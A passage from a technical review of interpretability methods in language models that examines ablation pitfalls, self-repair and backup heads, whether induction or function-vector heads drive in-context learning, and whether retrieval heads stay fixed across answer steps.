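Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$ and $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, the optimal constant is

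$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a), M(x))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs differ. Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it can't carry information about a particular one. Any additional damage from another fixed value must therefore come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". As a reference, they replaced each component's output with the output it gives when the same prompt has different names. The table covers attention heads and MLPs.

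| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Mean and resample ablation also overstated the damage, but their rankings of the components were much closer to the reference ranking.

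Replacing components with zeros can also make the damage look smaller than resampling does. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the reverse test, in which researchers keep only the components they think are responsible for a prediction and replace everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest was replaced with zeros and in 3% when it was replaced with resampled values. Most of what a model's components add at a position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting, so zeroing the rest of the model also removes this effect.

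Mean ablation has a different weakness, which is especially serious for function-vector heads. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt asks for an antonym, a head's average output still contains the information about the antonym task that Todd and colleagues add to a model to make it give antonyms. Mean ablation on such prompts could therefore leave the function vector intact and make the head seem useless. Replacing the head's output with an optimal constant fitted to a single task could do the same.

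The replacement prompts must therefore vary in the information the head is supposed to carry. For a function-vector head, they could mix several tasks or use shuffled answers. For a retrieval head, they could contain different needles.

### A measure that can still move

Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when the model gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 Small answered 0.0% of simple additions correctly, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%. A sufficiently damaging ablation would lower that score, but an ablation could also make the right word much less probable and still leave it ranked first.

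The log-probability of the right answer can fall in both cases. It averaged −7.44 nats (natural-log units) on the additions and −0.83 nats on the copying task. A log-probability of −0.83 is a probability of about 44%. If an ablation lowers it by 0.41 nats, the probability falls to about 29%, which may still be the highest of any word.

Ablation is not a useful test on a task the model can't do, even if the measure can register a change. GPT-2 Small gives the correct sums a typical probability of less than 0.1%. An ablation that lowers this further has disrupted the model's predictions of numbers, but it can't have damaged a working ability to add.

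### Held-out prompts and matched heads

If researchers test 144 heads on the same prompts, a few will rank highest partly by chance. Huang therefore split 200 copying prompts in half, used one half to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and measured those effects again on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

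Removing any head may do some harm, so the next step is to compare the chosen heads with others. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. For a stricter control, Huang drew another 1,000 sets that excluded the chosen five heads but had the same number of heads in each layer as they did.

| Heads | Mean fall in log-probability on held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
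| Random sets | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the control sets matched the chosen five. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage as the chosen heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this gives $p = 0.001$, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. With a single random set, as in some masking experiments on retrieval heads, the lowest possible value is 0.5. The contrast with a single set can be striking, but measuring how much random sets vary takes more than one. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) began with 20 sets, for which the lowest possible value is 0.048, and then used 250 for two of its comparisons.

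That study of vision-language models also matched heads by attention, drawing a replacement for each chosen head from those in the same layer that attended to images about as much. A similar control for retrieval heads would use heads that attend to the document about as much as retrieval heads do but don't pick out the needle. This would help separate copying the needle from reading the document.

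### Mattering for this task

Huang's five heads matter for the copying task, but this doesn't show that they are copying heads. A head might supply information that nearly every task requires, such as the identity of the current word. Removing it would damage copying along with most other tasks.

The copying task is a standard test of induction, but three of the five heads cannot be induction heads, because they are in the first layer and an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. These heads may supply something that the induction heads need, or something much more general. Huang does not claim that they perform induction.

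To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating the same heads on the additions from the effect on copying. Ablation also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that the chosen heads' difference was not clearly larger ($p = 0.078$).

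In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference fell to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). Ablating the chosen heads still damaged copying far more than ablating the control sets, but the evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying was weaker. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats ($p = 0.001$), but the comparison task was again addition, which that model can't do either.

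Another way to test specificity is to keep the task fixed and ablate components chosen for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) did this with six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used two automatic methods to find the most important attention heads and MLPs for each task. Ablating these generally did more harm than ablating random components of the same types. But ablating the components chosen for another task did nearly as much harm, with average gaps of 0.7 and 5.4 percentage points for the two methods.

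Many of the chosen components were MLPs, so the result may apply more to MLPs than to attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks under one method. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. The result was more specific for addition. Ablating the components chosen for addition but not for the task it was compared with removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

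The comparison task should be one that the model can do and that isn't expected to need the proposed function. Elhelo and Geva's ablation of year heads is a better example than comparing copying with addition, because Pythia 12B could do the other relations before the ablation and still did them well afterwards.

### Why a small drop does not prove a head idle

Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution to the logits and can also disrupt later layers, so McGrath and colleagues expected it to do at least as much damage as losing the direct contribution alone. They tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablating a layer usually did less damage than they expected.

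The explanation is self-repair. When the researchers removed the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

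Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head contributes to it directly. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

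Removing a head can lower the correct logit by less than the head contributed, partly because of the rescaling step before the unembedding matrix. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges what remains by 2%. The new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head's output has changed.

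Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M helped most, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream in every case, mean ablation in 98.75% of cases and resample ablation in 90.66%.

Another part of the compensation comes from later neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

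Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair works like this. They varied a component's signal gradually and measured how later components responded. The response of a backup that switches on only when needed should stay flat and then jump, but the responses of 68 of the 81 components they tested followed a straight line. Most of these 68 were already opposing the signal before any ablation. However, the researchers tested only components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the result may not apply to every kind of backup.

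*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for the idea that opposition between components is normal. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, without any ablation. GPT-2, where researchers first described backup heads, was one of the two exceptions.

Whichever account is right, a head can contribute a lot to the model's output and still cause only a small drop in performance when removed. Self-repair also varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model does better after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the most important heads, because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads have much larger effects than the rest. Heads near a cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

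This problem probably doesn't affect the three labels equally. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found that backup heads contributed more as more heads were removed. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads. Their measure covers only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it is a poor guide to function-vector heads, which work mainly through later layers.

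### One head or a group

Backup heads are well documented in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Three heads in GPT-2 Small normally copy the correct name to the output, and the model favours that name over the other by 2.57 logits. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers this margin by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

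The effects of ablating heads one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of ablating them together. Induction needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, so removing either one can stop it, and removing the other then has no further effect on induction. In the invented cases below, removing both heads always causes a drop of 4 logits.

| How the heads work together | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
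|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One depends on the other | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A ranking based on single ablations would miss both heads in the second row. Kadem and Zheng describe this as a problem for any test that assumes components work independently. Ablating both heads together would show that the pair matters, but the result is the same in all three rows, so it can't show what each head does. Huang's figure of 0.412 nats is an average over five heads removed one at a time, so it doesn't measure the damage from removing all five together.

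To find backups, Gong and colleagues first remove the known heads and then ablate each remaining head. They score a head $u$ by how much its effect grows once the known set $S$ has gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

On the name-copying task, this score ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed three other heads, causing similar overall damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads, not just to any damage of that size.

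### A checklist for ablation claims

- Check that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice before the output matrix.
- Replace the head's output with a mean or resampled value from prompts that vary in what the head is supposed to carry.
- Use tasks the model can do, and measure log-probability as well as accuracy.
- Choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.
- Compare them with many random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers.
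- Include a task that shouldn't need the heads before claiming a specific function.
- Ablate the heads both singly and together, and look for backups before calling a head idle.

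## Separating function-vector heads from induction heads

If a researcher ablates the 20 heads with the highest induction scores and the model gets worse at learning tasks from examples, a few of those heads may also carry function vectors and account for the whole drop. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses induction to learn tasks. Comparing the chosen heads with random ones doesn't rule out the function-vector explanation, because random heads rarely score high on either measure. Researchers have to score every head for both labels and then ablate heads that fit only one of them.

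### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying could not do this, since the answer to a new question is often missing from the prompt. They therefore suggested that similar heads also complete patterns loosely:

$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \to [B]$$

Here $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$, without being the same token.

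"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, and much of its evidence concerned timing. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and most of its in-context learning appeared. Changing the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time also changed when in-context learning improved. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

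Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small models without MLPs. For large models, they rated it as medium and only correlational.

They also measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A lower score means the model gains more from the earlier text. This measure doesn't require choosing a set of tasks, but they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific ability.

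*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that induction heads in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, overlapped with the heads that mattered for tasks given with a few examples. Nobody had yet described function-vector heads, so the study could not control for them. Heads that mattered little for the tasks also had a fair capacity to copy, which makes the overlap weaker evidence that the tasks depend on induction heads.

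### Few shared heads but correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score on repeated random tokens and a function-vector score from patching, then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

In seven models, no head was on both the function-vector list and the induction list. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Llama 2 7B has about 20 heads on each list, so even a 15% overlap would be only three heads. Some of the zeros are weak evidence of separation because 2% of a small model's heads is very few. Pythia-70M has 48 heads, so each list contains only one, and three other models have only two or three heads per list.

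In most models, the function-vector heads had induction scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. In a model with 1,000 heads, that is a rank of roughly 50 to 100, which is outside the top 20 but well above most heads. Ablating "induction heads" is therefore likely to remove some heads with relatively high function-vector scores.

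The correlation isn't surprising, because the leading function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the examples' answers, as induction heads would, and the induction score measures only attention.

### Ablation with exclusion

To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion:

1. Score every head for induction and for function vectors.
2. Mark the top 2% on each ranking.
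3. To ablate $n$ induction heads, go down the induction ranking and skip any head in the top 2% for function vectors.
4. To ablate $n$ function-vector heads, go down the other ranking and skip any head in the top 2% for induction.
5. Compare the results with the intact model and with the ablation of $n$ random heads.

In an invented model with 1,000 heads, the top 2% is the top 20. If the researcher ablates 20 heads of each kind, four of the heads might be treated like this:

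| Head | Induction rank | Function-vector rank | Ablated as induction head | Ablated as function-vector head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 300 | yes | no |
| B | 5 | 12 | no | no |
| C | 150 | 3 | no | yes |
| D | 18 | 45 | yes | no |

Head B could have caused a drop under either label, so it stays in the model both times.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads. They used 26 tasks to choose the function-vector heads and 19 other tasks to test the ablations, with ten examples in each prompt. They mainly used mean ablation, but they report that their findings also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with another head's output.

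In the first ablations, done without any exclusion, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which by itself would have supported the older view.

With exclusion, most of that damage disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Most of the induction heads' earlier effect therefore came from heads like B.

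The exclusion is incomplete, since a head like D still counts as an induction head despite its high function-vector score. But this makes the result for induction heads more convincing, because ablating them did little damage even though any function-vector heads left in the group should have increased it.

Induction heads may still matter for some tasks despite this result. Accuracy is an average over 19 tasks, which could hide a few that depend on copying, and other heads may have made up for some of the loss.

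### Opposite results on two measures

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations with the loss measure, using 10,000 texts from the Pile. They reversed the subtraction so that a higher value means more benefit from context:

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

When in-context learning was measured as lower loss late in a text, removing induction heads mattered more than removing function-vector heads in models with more than about 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The order was reversed when it was measured as accuracy on demonstrated tasks. Yin and Steinhardt consider this difference between measures the main reason their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues.

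Ordinary text often repeats itself, which helps explain the reversal. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. Suppose a third of tokens can be copied like this, and the model's loss on them is 1.2 lower at position 500 than at position 50. If its loss on all other tokens stays the same, the overall difference is 0.4. The model would seem good at in-context learning even if it could only copy from examples.

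Şahin and colleagues tested this by calculating the difference only on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied. The sudden improvement early in training, which Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads, did not appear on these texts, so it seems to come mostly from better copying.

### Heads that change during training

Induction heads might still help a model develop function-vector heads, even if the finished model hardly needs them for these tasks. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training.

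Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

They offer two conjectured explanations. The first is that induction is a simpler early mechanism that function vectors replace because they work better. This fits the order of events but doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

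The second possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention serves several functions, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against this, since function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction were still important for the tasks.

Accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads formed. Something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced that early gain, and induction is a reasonable candidate. But we can't tell from observing training whether function-vector heads would have formed without induction heads.

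Şahin and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they left a token out of the training loss whenever it completed a pair that had already appeared, which removed much of the training signal for copying.

| | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (of 128) whose induction score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 | 1 |
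| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average accuracy when the examples never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The 34 tasks, such as giving a country's capital, require more than copying. The model with suppressed copying did about as well on them as the model without suppression, and better when no example happened to share the right answer. It also developed function-vector heads, and ablations confirmed that these mattered for the tasks. It usually did worse on tasks that do require picking a word from the prompt.

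A third model, which ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens during training, still repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the loss of copying.

This is good evidence that function-vector heads don't need the usual burst of strong induction heads. It doesn't rule out a weaker role for induction, because some matching attention remained after the suppression. The models also performed poorly on many of the tasks. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, although two further seeds and a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

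In an earlier attempt to prevent copying, Şahin and colleagues penalized the attention pattern that defines an induction head. The pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. A head with a low induction score may therefore still be helping the model copy.

### Where induction heads still matter

The evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is stronger in small models than in large ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on task accuracy in Pythia-70M. But function-vector scores were very low in that model, perhaps because it is too small for such heads to develop. The heads they compared with induction heads may therefore barely qualify as function-vector heads.

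Even for copying, the effect of a single induction head varies between models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes removing the top induction head from small models and measuring their performance on a synthetic copying task. In OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, this hurt performance clearly more than removing random heads, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP in the same layer often hurt performance at least as much.

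The strongest remaining case is verbatim copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from "concept induction heads", which copy whole words. Some tokenizers split "waxwing", for example, into "w", "ax" and "wing". To find concept induction heads, the researchers patched in a head's output just before the model was due to repeat a word and measured whether this raised the probability of the word's second token, here "ax". A head that raises this probability is probably carrying information about more than the next token.

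When the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B were ablated, the model could no longer copy nonsense text but could still translate words. Ablating the concept heads damaged translation and left literal copying intact. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model tended to paraphrase a sentence it had been told to copy.

Concept heads resemble the loose induction that Olsson and colleagues had in mind, so their broad hypothesis may be partly right if "induction" includes copying meanings. But the standard induction test isn't designed to find these heads, because it uses random tokens, which have no shared meaning to copy.

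Concept heads also overlap with function-vector heads. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the top-scoring concept head was also the top function-vector head, and the two scores were weakly correlated in every model. Feucht and colleagues used translation prompts to separate the two functions. When they moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model translated the first prompt's word into Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the model translated the second prompt's word into Italian.

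This is stronger evidence for two functions than a small overlap between lists, because each intervention changed a different part of the answer. It doesn't show that each head has only one function, since the researchers patched the heads in groups.

### Recognizing a task and learning it

A function vector may combine two kinds of information. A prompt that labels film reviews as "positive" or "negative" shows both which answers are allowed and how to choose between them. Earlier work called these task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads for each.

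Their scores use the unembedding vectors of the labels. If $a$ is a head's output at the last token and $P$ projects it onto the space that these label vectors span, the recognition score is

$$\lVert P a \rVert$$

For the learning score, let $y$ be the correct label, $y'$ each incorrect one and $u$ a label's unembedding vector:

$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a^\top (u_y - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

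The numerator is the average margin by which the head favors the correct label over the others. The denominator keeps heads from scoring higher just because they affect all the labels strongly.

Suppose the correct label is "positive" and the two label vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Two invented heads might then score as follows:

| Head | Adds to "positive" | Adds to "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
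|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.28 |
| F | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Head E strongly promotes both labels but hardly distinguishes them. Head F has a smaller output, but it separates the right label from the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues ranked recognition heads and learning heads on seven classification datasets and ablated the top 3% of each, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label, though often the wrong one.

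Two changes to the prompts tested the split between recognition heads and learning heads. When the letters in the example texts were scrambled, which left no relation between texts and labels to learn, ablating the learning heads had very little effect. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", ablating the recognition heads did much less damage than it had with the original labels.

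Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. Ablating the induction heads also made the model stop giving valid labels, which appears to conflict with the exclusion result, in which induction heads hardly mattered.

The choice of heads explains part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues ablated the top induction heads whether or not they were also recognition heads, so the damage could have come from the heads that were both. They cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but that overlap was at most 15%.

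The choice of tasks probably matters too. A classification prompt usually contains the correct label several times, so a head that copies labels helps even if it can't choose between them. Şahin and colleagues' ordinarily trained model scored 64.6% on sentiment classification, but only 2.7% when none of the examples had the correct label. The test is harsh, since with two labels every example then shows the wrong one, but the result suggests that the model relied heavily on finding the label in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt mostly tested other kinds of task, many with answers that a model can't copy from the prompt.

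Recognition heads and learning heads also differ in their effects when used for steering. On classification prompts without examples, adding the outputs of recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples, while learning heads helped less. The outputs of learning heads worked better when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. A head's rank as a "task" head can therefore depend on whether the researcher tests it on choosing labels or on producing text.

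### Whether retrieval heads are induction heads

Retrieval heads and induction heads both find earlier text and copy it. According to Wu and colleagues, induction heads look for repeated patterns and infer a program from them, while retrieval heads redirect information according to the context. No published study appears to have compared the retrieval score and the induction score for every head in the same model, so the overlap between the two groups is unknown.

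A high retrieval score doesn't by itself show that a head does more than induction. Suppose a question about Mara's spare key makes the model repeat a needle of ten different tokens, starting with "Mara keeps". A pure induction head might miss the first token, because nothing before it matches the start of the needle. Once the model has written "Mara", the head can match it to "Mara" in the needle, attend to "keeps" and continue from there. It could copy the other nine tokens and score 0.9 without using the question.

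The first token of the answer is therefore the most informative. Bayram's simplified score is computed at this token, so it is better suited to finding heads that respond to the question. But the prompt must not end with the words that precede the answer in the needle. If both contain "the passphrase is", induction alone can find the passphrase.

A fair test would score every head for both retrieval and induction, ablate each type while excluding heads that also score high for the other, and measure accuracy separately on the first token and the rest. If removing retrieval heads with low induction scores mainly affected the first token, that would be a good reason to keep both labels. If removing them had little effect, "retrieval head" would mostly mean an induction head working over long distances.

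Searching for such a comparison by name can mislead, because papers may use the same name for different heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that "retrieval heads" are largely separate from "symbolic induction heads". But it studies abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, and its retrieval heads appear to be different from those that Wu and colleagues found with needle-in-a-haystack tests.

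## Whether the same heads retrieve on every question and at every step

The retrieval score is an average over hundreds of runs, so it can't show whether the same heads retrieve the answer in every run. A model might use a fixed set of heads to copy the answer whatever the question, or the heads might change with the question and even from one token of the answer to the next. If they change, a list of retrieval heads could be right on average and still leave out the heads that supplied a particular word.

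### Heads that are always active

Wu and colleagues found some support for both views. Besides the retrieval score, they calculated each head's activation frequency, the share of runs in which it copies at least one token of the needle. A head that copies a few tokens in every run can have the same retrieval score as one that copies the whole needle in only a few runs, but the first has an activation frequency of 1 and the second has a lower one.

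Twelve heads in Llama 2 7B 80K and 36 in Yi 6B 200K had an activation frequency of 1. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park".

These always-active heads don't copy at every step. A head counts as active in a run if it copies even one token of the needle. Only six heads in the Llama model have an average retrieval score above 0.5, so at least six of the 12 copy half of the needle or less on average. The test used only three needles, so the heads may not be active on every question.

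### Heads that copy at a single step

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores heads separately at each step of the answer. The needle is "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier, a long string of digits, letters and hyphens. A head counts as active at a step if it copies the token being generated, by the same rule as the original score.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some step. The active heads were compared with a fixed list of the 20 heads that ranked highest on average, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If heads A, B and C are active and the fixed list is B, C, D and E, the sets share two of five heads, so the similarity is 0.4.

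The average similarity between the active heads and the fixed top 20 was 0.35. Between the active heads at neighbouring steps it was 0.28, so two sets of 13 would share about six heads. When Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list to 100 heads, its similarity to the active heads fell to 0.12. They conclude that even a longer list leaves out most of the heads that retrieve.

That conclusion is wrong, because the similarity falls mainly as a result of the longer list. If 13 heads are active, their similarity to a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, even when all 13 are on it. More generally, if $n$ heads are active and $x$ of them are on a list of $k$ heads, then

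$$J = \frac{x}{k + n - x} \le \frac{x}{k}$$

The average number of active heads on the list is therefore at least $k$ times the average similarity. The last column below gives this lower bound, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Active heads per step | Active at some step | Similarity to top 20 | Similarity to top 100 | Active heads in top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
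| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.124 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.096 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.180 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.061 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4 mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.061 | 6.1 |

On this task, the fixed top 100 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, include nearly all the heads active at a typical step. The top 20 include fewer of them, roughly 9 of the 13 in Llama 3.1 8B.

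The total of 238 heads makes retrieval look more widely spread than it is. A single match at a single step adds a head to the total, so the total can only grow as researchers test more steps. Some matches may also be accidental, because the identifier contains several hyphens and repeats many of its characters. A head that attends to the wrong copy of a character can still get credit.

### Steady heads that look intermittent

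The turnover between neighbouring steps could partly come from the scoring rule, which uses only the position with the most attention. Suppose a head puts 40% of its attention on the correct needle token at three steps in a row, while its attention to the document's first token is 39%, 41% and 39%. The head gets credit at the first and third steps but not the second, although what it copies from the needle has hardly changed.

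A head's attention sometimes varies a lot with the question. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) shows that a retrieval head can spread its attention widely on one input and concentrate it on a few tokens on another. For the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of the attention. When attention is spread this widely, the position that receives the most is a poor guide to what the head is reading.

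In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) used a graded score instead. At each step, they recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any one position in the prompt, ignoring the opening tokens and the most recent ones. They ranked the heads by the sum of these shares over the whole answer and checked how well a single step predicted the ranking.

The last token of the prompt predicted it with an average rank correlation of 0.58, and the first token of the answer with 0.77. On a programming test, the correlation was 0.41 at the first generated token, because the answers usually begin with formatting, but rose to 0.77 at the first token with real content. Go and Park conclude that the active heads shift when the model starts to answer, and again on formatting tokens, but are otherwise stable.

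This result suggests that much of the apparent change in heads comes from mixing different kinds of token. In Lin and colleagues' task, the fixed words "The magic word is" and the random identifier may well depend on different heads. The result doesn't rule out the turnover they found, because a correlation of 0.77 over all heads is compatible with changes among the top dozen, and the graded score doesn't check whether a head attends to the right token.

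### Masking heads that have just copied

Lin and colleagues also argue that the fixed heads cannot replace the ones active at a given step. At each step, they ran the model normally, discarded the token it generated, masked every head that had copied that token, and ran the step again. For comparison, they masked either the highest-ranked fixed heads or random heads, in each case masking as many heads as were active on average.

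In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the active heads made the model fail at almost every document length and needle position, while masking the fixed heads made it fail only at some of them. This is good evidence that the heads copying a token matter for that token, but a weak test of the fixed list.

The experimenters chose the active heads after seeing which ones had just copied the token, whereas they chose the fixed heads from an average. If the top 20 contains about 9 of the 13 active heads, masking 13 fixed heads leaves at least 4 active ones unmasked at a typical step. Masking exactly the heads in use would therefore do more damage than masking a fixed selection, even if the model always drew on the same 100 heads.

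The comparison also matches the number of heads only on average. The number of active heads had a standard deviation of 7.7, so the researchers masked many more than 13 at some steps. A single wrong character made the whole answer count as a failure, so the damage at those steps could easily decide the result.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues masked increasing numbers of active heads and checked whether others started copying in response. When they masked five or more, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 became active at the step with the most replacements in each run. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

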